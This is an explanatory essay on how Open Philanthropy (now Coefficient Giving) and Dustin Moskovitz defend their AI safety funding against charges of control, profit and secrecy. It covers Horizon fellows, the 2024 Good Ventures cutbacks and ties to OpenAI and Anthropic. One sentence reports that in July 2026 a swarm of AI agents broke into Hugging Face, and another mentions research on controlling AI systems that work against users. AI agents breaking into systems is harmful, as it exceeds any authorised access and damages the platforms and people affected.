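# How Open Philanthropy and Dustin Moskovitz defend their AI safety funding

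## Who pays for AI safety work and what the funders are accused of

Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is an American organisation that looks for good uses of charitable money and recommends them to wealthy donors. It is the largest philanthropic funder of work on catastrophic risk from AI, meaning the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and then the software company Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former Wall Street Journal reporter. The couple founded their philanthropy, Good Ventures, in 2011. They write in *Our Story* that even then they knew they wanted to give away the vast majority of their wealth.

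Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Good Ventures provides the money and Open Philanthropy provides the staff. The two are not completely separate, since Moskovitz also sits on Open Philanthropy's board.

Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find where money and work do the most good, strongly influenced the choice of causes. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traces the movement to the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. Some of its members came to think that preventing human extinction should come before more immediate causes. The movement's reputation suffered badly in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and ruined its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's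 biggest benefactors. Open Philanthropy still funds much of the movement's infrastructure. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, defends the movement's aim but concedes that the label has "a lot of baggage".

Berger said so in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, which also puts total giving at $7 billion so far, with about $2 billion expected in 2026. Those sums cover every cause, including malaria, vaccines and farm animals. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that philanthropists gave $9 billion to $15 billion for climate work in 2023, roughly 20 times what they gave for AI safety and security in 2024. This implies that the whole AI safety field received about $450 million to $750 million that year, and the organisation admits that it and Good Ventures account for "a concentrated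 share". In November 2025, a single grant of $36 million went to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their users.

### How a grant is made

Staff investigate the organisation or person that would receive a grant, check the proposal against any legal limits on the funds, and make a formal recommendation. The company that employs most of them generally doesn't pay for grants itself. Coefficient Giving explains that the recommendation goes to a separate body, which does its own legal checks, decides whether to approve the grant, and pays it. This body is often the Good Ventures Foundation or a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity whose donor advises on where the money goes. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* also lists a public charity of its own and a "social welfare organization", a legal form that gives an American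 nonprofit more freedom to lobby.

The donors have the final say on grants but rarely refuse one. Over 99% of recommended grants have ultimately gone through, according to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*. That could mean that the donors defer to the staff, or that the staff know in advance what the donors will pay for. An older internal rule, which Open Philanthropy published, suggests the second. At least 90% of a programme officer's grants had to be ones that Tuna and Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive, could easily imagine supporting if they knew more. Under such a rule, the couple's judgement shapes grants long before anyone writes a recommendation. The couple also limit which areas receive funding, as when Good Ventures withdrew from a handful of sub-causes (strands of work inside a larger funding area) in 2024.

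Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 because it wanted to look less like one family's office. For most of its history it had worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Since then, Coefficient Giving (2025) reports, other donors had given over $100 million on its advice in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025, compared with more than $4 billion from Moskovitz and Tuna over the years. The leadership had begun to consider a new name in February 2025, so the change was probably not a response to the attacks that autumn, even though it came close to them.

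### How the accusation grew

In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published on 13 October 2023, Politico argued that Open Philanthropy had built a network of people and institutions in Washington that was pushing lawmakers to focus on speculative dangers of future AI. This focus, it said, would draw attention away from harms already happening, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy, and might benefit leading AI companies with ties to the funders.

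Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen technology fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It also gave large sums directly to institutions that Washington relies on for technical advice. RAND received $15.5 million in April and May 2023 for research on AI and biosecurity, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology received $97 million in two grants. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, compared the network to the one that former Google chief Eric Schmidt had built, and complained that it was "all kind of hidden".

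The quarrel resumed in California two years later. Encode, an AI policy nonprofit with three full-time staff, had worked for SB 53, a state law that makes developers of the most advanced models publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. It had also filed a brief that supported some of Elon Musk's arguments in his lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI sent subpoenas to Encode and to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. On 10 October 2025, Calvin publicly accused the company of intimidation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered the same day in a post quoted by Goldman (2025) in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*. Kwon wrote that Encode had not "fully disclosed" its funding and that OpenAI wanted to know whether the group was working with third parties who had a commercial interest in harming the company.

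Kwon was thinking of Musk. The subpoena, which thezvi transcribed in *OpenAI #15*, demands the identity of every Encode funder, with amounts and dates, but the outsiders it singles out are Musk and his associates, Meta, Mark Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. It does not mention Moskovitz. Encode replied that Musk does not fund it. Some of OpenAI's suspicions were thin. It saw a link to Musk because the chair of another group critical of OpenAI lived in a house belonging to a company called Tesla Place, which the owners had named after the street. But The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* quotes one of OpenAI's lawyers, Ann O'Leary, asking more broadly whether the groups' backers hold "direct equity stakes in competitors". That would describe both Musk and Moskovitz, an early investor in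 OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI and crypto czar, joined in on 14 October. He accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Regulatory capture means that a company bends the rules of its industry to its own advantage. TechCrunch's article on Sacks and Kwon summarized part of their complaint as a charge about "billionaire puppet masters". That phrase is now associated with the whole dispute, but it was the reporter's. Neither man had yet criticized Open Philanthropy by name.

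Sacks did so in November, in a post on X that blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of groups funded by a few effective altruist billionaires, including Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. As evidence he cited the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had traced more than $1 billion to a small group of donors, with Open Philanthropy the largest by far. Sacks kept making the accusation after he left the czar's post. He had just launched his own AI super PAC when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) covered the accusation in April. Coefficient Giving declined to comment.

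The accusers make three different claims that are easily confused. The first is that the donors control what the groups say, so the groups only look independent. The second is that the donors stand to profit, because they own shares in companies that would gain from the rules their grantees propose. The third is that the funding is secret, so lawmakers and the public cannot see whose money is behind the advice. None of these claims implies the others. A donor could publish every grant and still dictate to the grantees, or could hold a fortune in AI shares and leave the grantees alone. Politico's sources made all three claims. Kwon complained about secrecy and a possible commercial motive. In October, Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking profit, and in November he accused the donors of control.

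### The general defence

Open Philanthropy replied to Sacks through a spokesperson, in a short statement that Roytburg published on 10 November 2025. The spokesperson said that technology and science have "drastically improved human well-being" and that AI could speed up research and economic growth. The spokesperson added that AI also brings unprecedented risks, "a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum", and that the organisation supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage them. The statement answers the "doomer" label but, apart from the word "nonpartisan", doesn't address the accusations about control, profit and secrecy.

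Berger and his colleague Emily Oehlsen had already made a much fuller case in a series of three essays, the last of which appeared on 2 October 2025, before Kwon's and Sacks's remarks. In *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety*, they first argue that new ideas have done more than anything else to raise living standards, but whoever pays for an idea captures only a small part of the benefit. They cite an estimate by Ben Jones and Larry Summers that each dollar of research and development returns about $14 to society. Companies and governments therefore spend too little on it, they argue, and a philanthropist can do unusual good by filling the gap. Open Philanthropy accordingly pays for vaccine trials, campaigns to allow more housing, and research on how to fund science better.

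Berger and Oehlsen also argue that safety is itself a kind of progress. A safer technology is a better one, and an accident can stop a technology altogether. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, they write, no new American nuclear plant came online for 30 years. Safety work can also make a product more useful, as with self-driving cars.

Berger and Oehlsen then apply the same test to AI, asking where the market spends too little. They argue that companies already have strong commercial reasons to make models more capable. But everyone benefits from protection against catastrophe, so no company can earn back its full value, and a company that slows down to be careful may lose to one that does not. Governments also react slowly. Berger and Oehlsen think the median outcome of AI is probably very positive, but they put most of their AI money into preventing the worst outcomes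 because those would be so bad, the market neglects them, and Open Philanthropy is "very small" beside the AI industry as a whole.

If this is right, critics cannot conclude that a funder dislikes AI just because it spends mostly on AI's dangers. But the argument assumes that the worst cases are likely enough to justify guarding against them, which Sacks rejects. Berger and Oehlsen acknowledge how uncertain such judgements are. A report by their colleague Matt Clancy found that the benefits of science far outweigh the forecast harms if one leaves aside extreme risks, which are hard to forecast. Berger and Oehlsen see no principled reason to leave those risks aside, and their biosecurity staff think the forecasts are too low.

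They also grant that caution can do damage, as when research ethics boards delay harmless studies for months, environmental reviews block clean energy, and restrictions on nuclear power go too far. Three Mile Island is an awkward example for them because they use it to show the harm of neglecting safety, yet add that nuclear power is one of the safest sources of energy. Sacks says the public is turning against AI in the same way, out of fear of a fairly safe technology.

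The claim to be "very small" depends on the comparison. The accusation concerns the groups that advise governments about AI risk, and Open Philanthropy is very large compared with their other funders. Like any philanthropist, it is small next to spending on AI data centres, which passed $200 billion in 2024.

The second essay, *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, has more to offer on control. In it, Berger and Oehlsen say that they deliberately support experts who disagree with them and with each other. Their best example is a pair of papers from groups they had funded. One found that language models could help people with little or no laboratory training to develop new pathogens, while the other, from RAND, found that current models did not substantially raise the risk of a biological attack. They also gave the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that challenged their own views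 on AI risk. These examples are decent evidence that grantees can reach unwelcome conclusions. They are a weaker answer to Politico's version of the charge, which is that the donor has power through choosing the subject, because both papers are about AI and bioweapons rather than bias or privacy. Open Philanthropy also takes positions on policy. The same essay commends SB 53 and a bipartisan federal bill as examples of valuable work, though Berger and Oehlsen say they are sceptical of most regulation aimed at smaller harms.

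The third essay comes close to conceding that concentrated funding is a problem. It invites other donors to "correct our blind spots", and says that many leading grantees want to get only a minority of their money from any single source, such as Good Ventures. It admits one such blind spot, having been slow to see that technical safety research had become more worthwhile.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, the interviewer suggested that giving millions to effective altruists amounts to "enabling the whole lot of them". Moskovitz answered that there is no effective altruist organisation to give to, and that the people in question fight with each other constantly. "We give particular orgs money to do particular things", he said. He acknowledged involvement in one contested policy, restricting chip exports, but said most of the rest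 had "gotten nowhere". The interview took place on 10 October, four days before Sacks's first attack. The documented reply to Sacks came from Open Philanthropy.

### Did the money create the distrust?

In his November post, Sacks went beyond the older complaints and claimed that donor money had changed what ordinary Americans think. He cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China see more benefit than harm in AI, compared with 39% in the United States, and attributed the difference to "propaganda money".

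The comparison with China would show that the donors changed American opinion only if Americans would otherwise have felt roughly as the Chinese do. There is no reason to assume this about two countries with such different governments, media and recent economic histories. Sacks could have tested his claim better by tracking American opinion as the grants grew, or by comparing the United States with other rich democracies where the donors spend little, but he did neither. Much of the billion dollars also went to studying the risk rather than warning people about it.

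Matthew Adelstein, a 21-year-old student who writes a Substack on effective altruism, made a different objection when Roytburg asked him. He said people mostly worry about cheating, bias and job loss, which are not the fears that the billionaires talk about. This is a good argument, because a successful campaign about extinction should have left people afraid of extinction. But Adelstein cited no survey and is hardly a neutral witness. Talk of catastrophe may also make people more suspicious of AI in general, including of what it will do to their jobs. If Adelstein is right about what people fear, donor money seems not to have crowded out these everyday concerns, at least among the public, though critics in 2023 worried that it would.

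Adelstein also argued that a risk does not become less real because some rich people believe in it. That is plainly true, but it does not answer Sacks's question about the source of public opinion.

Open Philanthropy could not claim to be indifferent to public opinion, because Berger and Oehlsen list "building broad public awareness" of AI's risks, and good journalism about AI, among the kinds of work they value. The other side also spends on persuasion. Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by tech investors and AI firms, had raised more than $100 million by autumn 2025. Sacks would need to show that the donors' share of this spending was decisive, which nobody has done.

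In September 2026, Sacks told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". By then, Americans also had a more recent reason to worry than anything a foundation had funded. In July, a swarm of AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI brought in two outside groups to analyse the breach, including Redwood Research.

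## Does the donor control the groups that receive the money?

Critics who say that Moskovitz controls AI safety groups can mean that his advisers founded them, that he and his advisers choose which groups and subjects to fund, or that someone tells the groups what to say. Only the last would make a group a mouthpiece, since a funder can start a group and then leave it alone, and every funder has to choose what to fund. But that choice matters more when the groups have almost no other funders to ask.

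### Horizon and its fellows

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a good test of whether Open Philanthropy founds the groups it funds and whether it dictates to them. Horizon places the technology fellows whom Politico found across Washington and pays their salaries, which American law allows nonprofits to do. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* says Open Philanthropy "effectively created" Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of fellows. By October 2023, Horizon fellows were working on AI or biosecurity for Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the top three lieutenants on AI legislation to Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer. Another fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to get a licence for work on advanced AI.

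Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, told Politico that Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, until they could set up their own legal entity. Even then, he said, Open Philanthropy had no "active role" in screening candidates, training them or finding them posts. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, said that the programme does not exist to pursue "particular policy goals". He said Horizon does not choose applicants for believing in long-term AI risks or steer fellows towards particular offices in Congress. He described Horizon as independent by then, but didn't answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

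A document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022 complicates both replies. In it, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its "interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts", and that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect candidates to share a particular worldview. By the time Politico looked, Horizon's page about the fellowship no longer had this language.

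Zwetsloot's statement can still be literally true, since someone can be interested in a risk without believing it is large. But people who apply because catastrophe interests them are probably more worried about it than the average technologist. Levine's denial is harder to reconcile with the document, because whoever describes the candidates a programme wants has taken some part in screening, even if someone else reads the applications.

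None of this shows that anyone told a fellow what to advise. Heinrich's office said that its fellow always worked under senior aides, and Young's said that its fellow, a biosecurity specialist, had little to do with AI policy. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. That objection applies even if no one gives the fellows instructions. An office with few technical staff will tend to rely on the expert it has, and Horizon's founders and funder had decided what sort of expert to offer.

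The Washington Examiner provided more evidence in 2025, in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Good Ventures had given Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, so Horizon was still receiving money from its first funder after becoming a separate organisation. Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Two fellows whom Horizon profiled had worked on chip export controls, a contested policy in which Moskovitz has acknowledged some involvement. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign buyers for the best chips. His office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

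Other fellows, however, had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against burdensome regulation. This is decent evidence that the funder didn't dictate fellows' opinions, because it would be unlikely to choose those. Horizon said that host offices alone decide what fellows work on.

The larger think tanks also deny that their funder directs them. RAND told Politico that its guidelines "prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes", and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology claimed "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations. Any think tank would say this, so the statements prove little. The terms of RAND's 2023 grants are more informative. Open Philanthropy left the money to the discretion of RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, and had little need to give him instructions, since he was a prominent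 figure in effective altruism and had recommended AI licensing to Congress.

### The narrowing of 2024

The donors' power to choose what they fund became much more visible in June 2024, when Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of sub-causes. These made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. Good Ventures also said it would stop expanding into new causes "by default" in the near term, though it expected to keep increasing its giving to existing ones.

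Good Ventures said its rapid expansion had "stretched us too thin". Every new cause and sub-cause took its leaders' time and energy, and they wanted to concentrate on work in which they felt "more bought in". Good Ventures said the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work, and admitted that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities to do good. It also said that it had made the decision itself, not the staff of Open Philanthropy.

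Berger apologised to the grantees who had lost support. He warned that "such a high degree of reliance on one funder" was a structural risk, especially for work on global catastrophes. His staff would now need a stronger case for any grant that might take up the donors' limited attention.

Good Ventures did not list the areas it was leaving, but they included the welfare of wild animals and of farmed invertebrates such as shrimp and insects. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore digital minds, the question of whether AI systems could matter morally in their own right, as a new area, but Good Ventures declined to fund it.

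A donor can provide most of the money in a very small field with five per cent of a very large budget. The Navigation Fund, another donor, agreed to fill the funding gap at Wild Animal Initiative, a research charity, through 2026, according to the Forum post *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*. It also committed to sustaining work on insects at Rethink Priorities, a research group, but some of the group's other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure replacement funding.

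### What Moskovitz said about his own power

Moskovitz defended the decision at length on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site. His main opponent was Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs the discussion site LessWrong. Habryka knew the funders well, but he had a stake in the decision because Lightcone was among the groups that could no longer get their money.

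The Forum now labels Moskovitz's comments "[anonymous]". A stored copy of his user page confirms that he wrote the comments about his power, his board seat and his wish for agency over grants. The copy does not include his admission about trust or the remark he withdrew. The evidence that he wrote those is that other users in the conversation address the writer as Dustin.

Habryka suspected that "limited capacity" was a euphemism. He guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna had strong opinions about grants that might damage their reputation, or that were "weird" in ways that harmed them. Moskovitz first called this "basically right" and added that the harm fell on the whole movement. Research on digital minds, for example, could lead people to think AI safety was about conscious machines out of *Terminator*. When readers concluded that he was mostly worried about publicity, he took the remark back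 and said they had misunderstood what he was agreeing with.

The retraction seems partly fair. In other comments, Moskovitz wrote about energy and conviction as well as reputation. He had thought for a long time about insect welfare and still wasn't persuaded that it deserved money that could help chickens, cows or pigs. He was also anxious about retribution for the couple's national political work. But his example about digital minds did concern public perception, so the readers had some basis for their point.

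Habryka had urged Moskovitz to let his advisers at Open Philanthropy judge whether a project reduced AI risk. Moskovitz answered that he could not know everyone involved and had disagreed with too many outcomes to trust by default. He added, "I don't sufficiently trust OPs judgement either". He said that he and his wife had first tried to deal with the problem grant by grant, "with a scalpel". When this failed, they turned to broad exclusions, which Habryka called a blacklist.

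This admission weakens any defence that relies on the separation between the donor and the staff. The staff investigate and recommend, but in 2024 the donor overruled them on which subjects were worth funding because he doubted their judgement.

Moskovitz wrote that "my apparent power comes from not having alternate funding sources", not from structural control. He said he would be happy to leave Open Philanthropy's board, or to enlarge it to dilute his vote, which was not a controlling one. He added that he had never wanted to dominate the field and that other donors would give Open Philanthropy real independence. But he also wrote "I do want agency over our grants" and said he was tired of finding that he had paid for a platform for somebody he loathed.

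These positions are consistent. Moskovitz wants to keep the right to refuse, and he wants other donors so that his refusals matter less. The first wish is hard to object to, since few people would accept a duty to pay for things they dislike. Still, the distinction between structural control and a lack of alternatives is little comfort to a grantee that may have to close if the only large funder refuses it. Moskovitz's departure from the board would not have removed that risk.

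Moskovitz once proposed endowing an independent organisation that would make its own grants, so that he could say the decisions were out of his hands. His team told him critics would never accept this, and he came to agree. In 2019 he and his wife had made a grant for unrelated work to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. Many people in the city still resented Moskovitz for backing Boudin, though he said he had not even voted for him.

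Accusing a donor of controlling his grantees may lead him to control them more. If the public blames him for whatever they do, he has a reason to supervise them more closely and to avoid funding unpredictable groups.

Habryka also argued that Open Philanthropy had helped create the dependence Moskovitz regretted. He had worked on Lightspeed Grants, a system meant to let more donors give to these causes. He said Open Philanthropy had declined to fund it and its staff had discouraged him from such projects for years. Moskovitz apologised for any discouragement and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the lost time. He had taken the arrival of FTX, whose founder was also a large donor, as a sign that more funders would follow.

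### The dispute over conservative groups

Habryka wrote on LessWrong that, from what he had heard, Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center", because Moskovitz was active in the Democratic Party and did not want the association. If this was right, the largest funder was pushing AI safety towards one party without telling any grantee what to say.

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance and policy at Open Philanthropy, responded to this and other criticisms on the Forum in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (November 2024). He wrote that almost all the American work his organisation funded was nonpartisan or bipartisan. He said that most people in AI policy were personally left of centre, which made work with conservative audiences "especially urgent and neglected", and that his team regularly recommended such work "to several funders".

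A reader noticed that Muehlhauser had not named Good Ventures among those funders. Five days later, he confirmed that Good Ventures had told his team it was not the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". He said that the boundaries were fuzzy, might shift, and were far from what Habryka had claimed. Good Ventures paid for plenty of work that engaged with Republicans, including Horizon's.

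So Habryka had exaggerated a real restriction. Horizon, a nonpartisan fellowship that sends people to Republican offices, is a good counterexample to his broad claim, but the restriction concerned conservative advocacy groups, and Horizon is not one of them.

The two men then disagreed about whether it mattered. Muehlhauser said that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available from other donors for right-of-centre work, and that his team had found few good proposals despite years of searching. Habryka thought the funders' choices had partly caused this shortage. A conservative who knows that the biggest donor probably won't fund a right-of-centre group may never start one, and so would not show up in Muehlhauser's search. Neither offered evidence that could distinguish this effect from a lack of interested conservatives.

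Muehlhauser also defended the independence of existing grantees. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it about basic premises, including some who doubted that AI posed a catastrophic risk at all. Several grantees regularly criticised leading AI companies. He later posted examples that a colleague had collected of staff and grantees doing so. The list initially included two writers from Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox, but he withdrew them when a reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy did not fund the section.

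A hand-picked list can show that grantees criticize AI companies, but not how often. Such criticism is also weak evidence of independence from the funder, because Muehlhauser himself agreed with it and thought grantees voiced it too rarely. Criticism of Moskovitz would be a harder test. Habryka's "honest best guess" was that a group could lose its chance of a grant from Good Ventures by criticizing him, but he named no group this had happened to.

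### How far the field depends on one donor

Habryka estimated that Good Ventures supplied at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser replied that this was untrue, including for his own team. Habryka then said his estimate excluded money that other donors would have given anyway, and granted that the share could be substantially lower in AI governance.

A simple count of the money favours Muehlhauser. Other donors gave over $100 million on Open Philanthropy's advice in 2024, and Habryka himself put Good Ventures' yearly giving through the organisation at about $600 million, so Good Ventures' share is roughly 85%. If Open Philanthropy deserves credit for only half of the outside money, as Habryka assumed for one joint project, the share rises to about 92%. These sums cover all causes, so the share for AI safety may differ. On either figure, though, a group that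 loses Good Ventures loses by far the largest donor, and Muehlhauser wrote that the other funders decline most of what his team recommends to them.

A donor in this position can shape a field without giving orders, because people adjust to what they expect the donor to like. Moskovitz came close to conceding this when Habryka described how the cuts had made people more cautious. He accepted that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", said he had not intended it, and promised to try to mitigate it.

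Funding also affects who enters a field. In 2019 Open Philanthropy made a first grant of $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. The early grant could have influenced which problems get attention even if nobody told these researchers what to conclude. Most successful philanthropy has this kind of influence, and Berger presents MATS as one of his organisation's best bets.

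In that letter, Berger warns his staff against fitting grantees into their own vision "almost like subcontractors". He also wants staff to recruit founders and help create new organisations, since some of their best grants began that way. So more groups may start the way Horizon did.

The donors have since relaxed some of the limits. On 1 October 2025, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures was again open to funding work on digital minds. Good Ventures would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, and a few smaller areas, case by case. The announcement came two weeks before Sacks attacked Anthropic, so it was not a concession to him. It did not mention wild animals or invertebrates, and Open Philanthropy played down the change because it was working more with other donors. The change showed how much still depended on what one couple was willing to support.

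Other donors have become more important, but not yet enough to end the dependence. In 2025, they supplied over $200 million, about a fifth, of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed. Good Ventures is growing too. In November 2026, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures announced a further $3.5 billion for global health (Reid 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). In AI safety, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan 2026) described Redwood Research as operating on its $36 million grant.

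The most likely new donors are people who have become rich from AI. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) lists the OpenAI Foundation and employees of the leading AI companies among the field's funders, along with Moskovitz and the technology investor Jaan Tallinn. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. If much of this goes to AI safety, grantees will find it easier to survive if Moskovitz refuses to fund them, but more of their money will come from people with a stake in the companies the grantees study.

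## Do the funders stand to profit?

Moskovitz had such a stake long before the new donors did. When journalists first questioned his motives, in 2023, he owned shares in Anthropic, his philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million, and a senior adviser was married to Anthropic's president. Most of these ties have since weakened. The shares have risen enormously in value, but Moskovitz and his wife have given them to a nonprofit. The gift largely answers the charge of personal profit, but it leaves a problem for groups that assess Anthropic and depend on grants.

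### The ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million for OpenAI, then a nonprofit, at $10 million a year for three years. As part of the arrangement, Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, joined OpenAI's board and helped oversee its safety and governance work. He left the board in 2021, as Mathews and Goldman report in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (2025). At the time of the grant, Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who was a researcher at OpenAI and a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy disclosed these relationships in its write-up of the grant.

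OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's company, Asana, in 2016, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The investment linked Altman to Asana's financial success but didn't give Moskovitz a share of OpenAI.

Moskovitz did own shares in Anthropic, which the Amodeis and other former OpenAI employees founded. In 2021 he took part in the company's first large fundraising round, which raised $124 million, and he also served as a non-voting board observer. By October 2023 Muehlhauser, the Open Philanthropy programme officer, held one of the four seats on Anthropic's board. Karnofsky, by then Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy, had married Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.

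Muehlhauser gave up the seat in May 2024 to concentrate on his work at Open Philanthropy, as Anthropic announced at the time. None of the seven directors whom Anthropic listed in 2026 works for the funder. Some of the funder's former staff now work for Anthropic, however. Karnofsky, who is still married to Daniela Amodei, joined in January 2025 and works on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of powerful models. Carlsmith, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, followed that autumn to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude, as he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025).

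### The replies of 2023

Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, told Politico that the OpenAI money was "to support work on AI safety, not an equity investment". He said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and that it was "misguided" to think money motivated Open Philanthropy, its funders or its grantees.

He was right about the equity, which matters because a grant earns the donor nothing, however valuable the recipient becomes. His account of the grant's purpose was a little generous. Good Ventures recorded it as "general support", which OpenAI could spend on any of its work, and noted that OpenAI mostly worked on advancing the state of the art in AI.

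In the remarks Politico printed, Levine did not discuss Karnofsky, who has openly acknowledged a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. Karnofsky was a senior member of Open Philanthropy's staff in 2023, and both he and Moskovitz stood to gain if these companies prospered. This doesn't show that Karnofsky ever recommended a grant for money.

Moskovitz told Politico that any returns from his investment in Anthropic would be "entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work". He said he had invested for the same reason he made grants, to draw attention to safety. The pledge was a good answer, but he had not yet fulfilled it.

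The complaint on the Effective Altruism Forum was that the OpenAI grant might have helped create a dangerous company. After rereading messages from 2016 and talking with Karnofsky, Moskovitz replied that he saw an "effectively 0%" chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant. He thought OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have done its 2019 fundraising and created its for-profit company earlier, or that its first backers might have given more.

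Moskovitz also rejected the idea that OpenAI could not have reached its billion-dollar investment without the grant. He argued that OpenAI would have needed to raise only another $30 million, at any valuation, and that a team with such strong professional backgrounds could have done that. This is plausible, though he is judging his own decision. If the grant delayed the for-profit company, as he claims, it was a poor way to make money from AI. But the less OpenAI needed the grant, the more the grant's value depends on the board seat. Moskovitz said that Karnofsky had used the seat to press safety and governance concerns, but that it is hard to establish what difference a board member makes.

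### Who gains from regulation

An investor in Anthropic would profit from his grantees' policy work only if the policies helped Anthropic. In 2023 the argument was mostly about requiring licences for work on advanced AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that only some companies could cope with licensing, so it would entrench "existing monopolies". Venkatasubramanian agreed that limits on who may work on "risky" AI would favour today's leading companies.

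Levine argued the reverse, writing that rules on the most advanced AI models would impose costs "specifically for companies that already have vast resources", while start-ups and independent researchers with less dangerous systems would avoid them.

The two sides have different small companies in mind. Levine assumes that the law exempts smaller developers and that they are content to stay exempt, while Raji and Venkatasubramanian assume that challengers want to build frontier models too. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with revenue of $20 billion, but 20% at a challenger with revenue of $100 million. A start-up that stays below the threshold pays nothing and gains a little, as Levine says, but one that tries to cross it faces a proportionally heavier burden than the leaders do. Raji's case matters more for the accusation, because the leaders'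 most serious rivals are trying to build the same kind of model. Her objection is weaker against laws such as SB 53, which do not make developers wait for permission.

Critics who see a deliberate scheme also have to explain why Anthropic didn't seem to want licensing. Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". Meanwhile, several people at think tanks that Open Philanthropy funded were promoting it. Jeff Alstott of RAND had shared a detailed licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security also argued for licensing. A company can benefit from a rule it opposes, but promoting a rule that Anthropic didn't seem to want would be an odd way to help Moskovitz's investment in the company.

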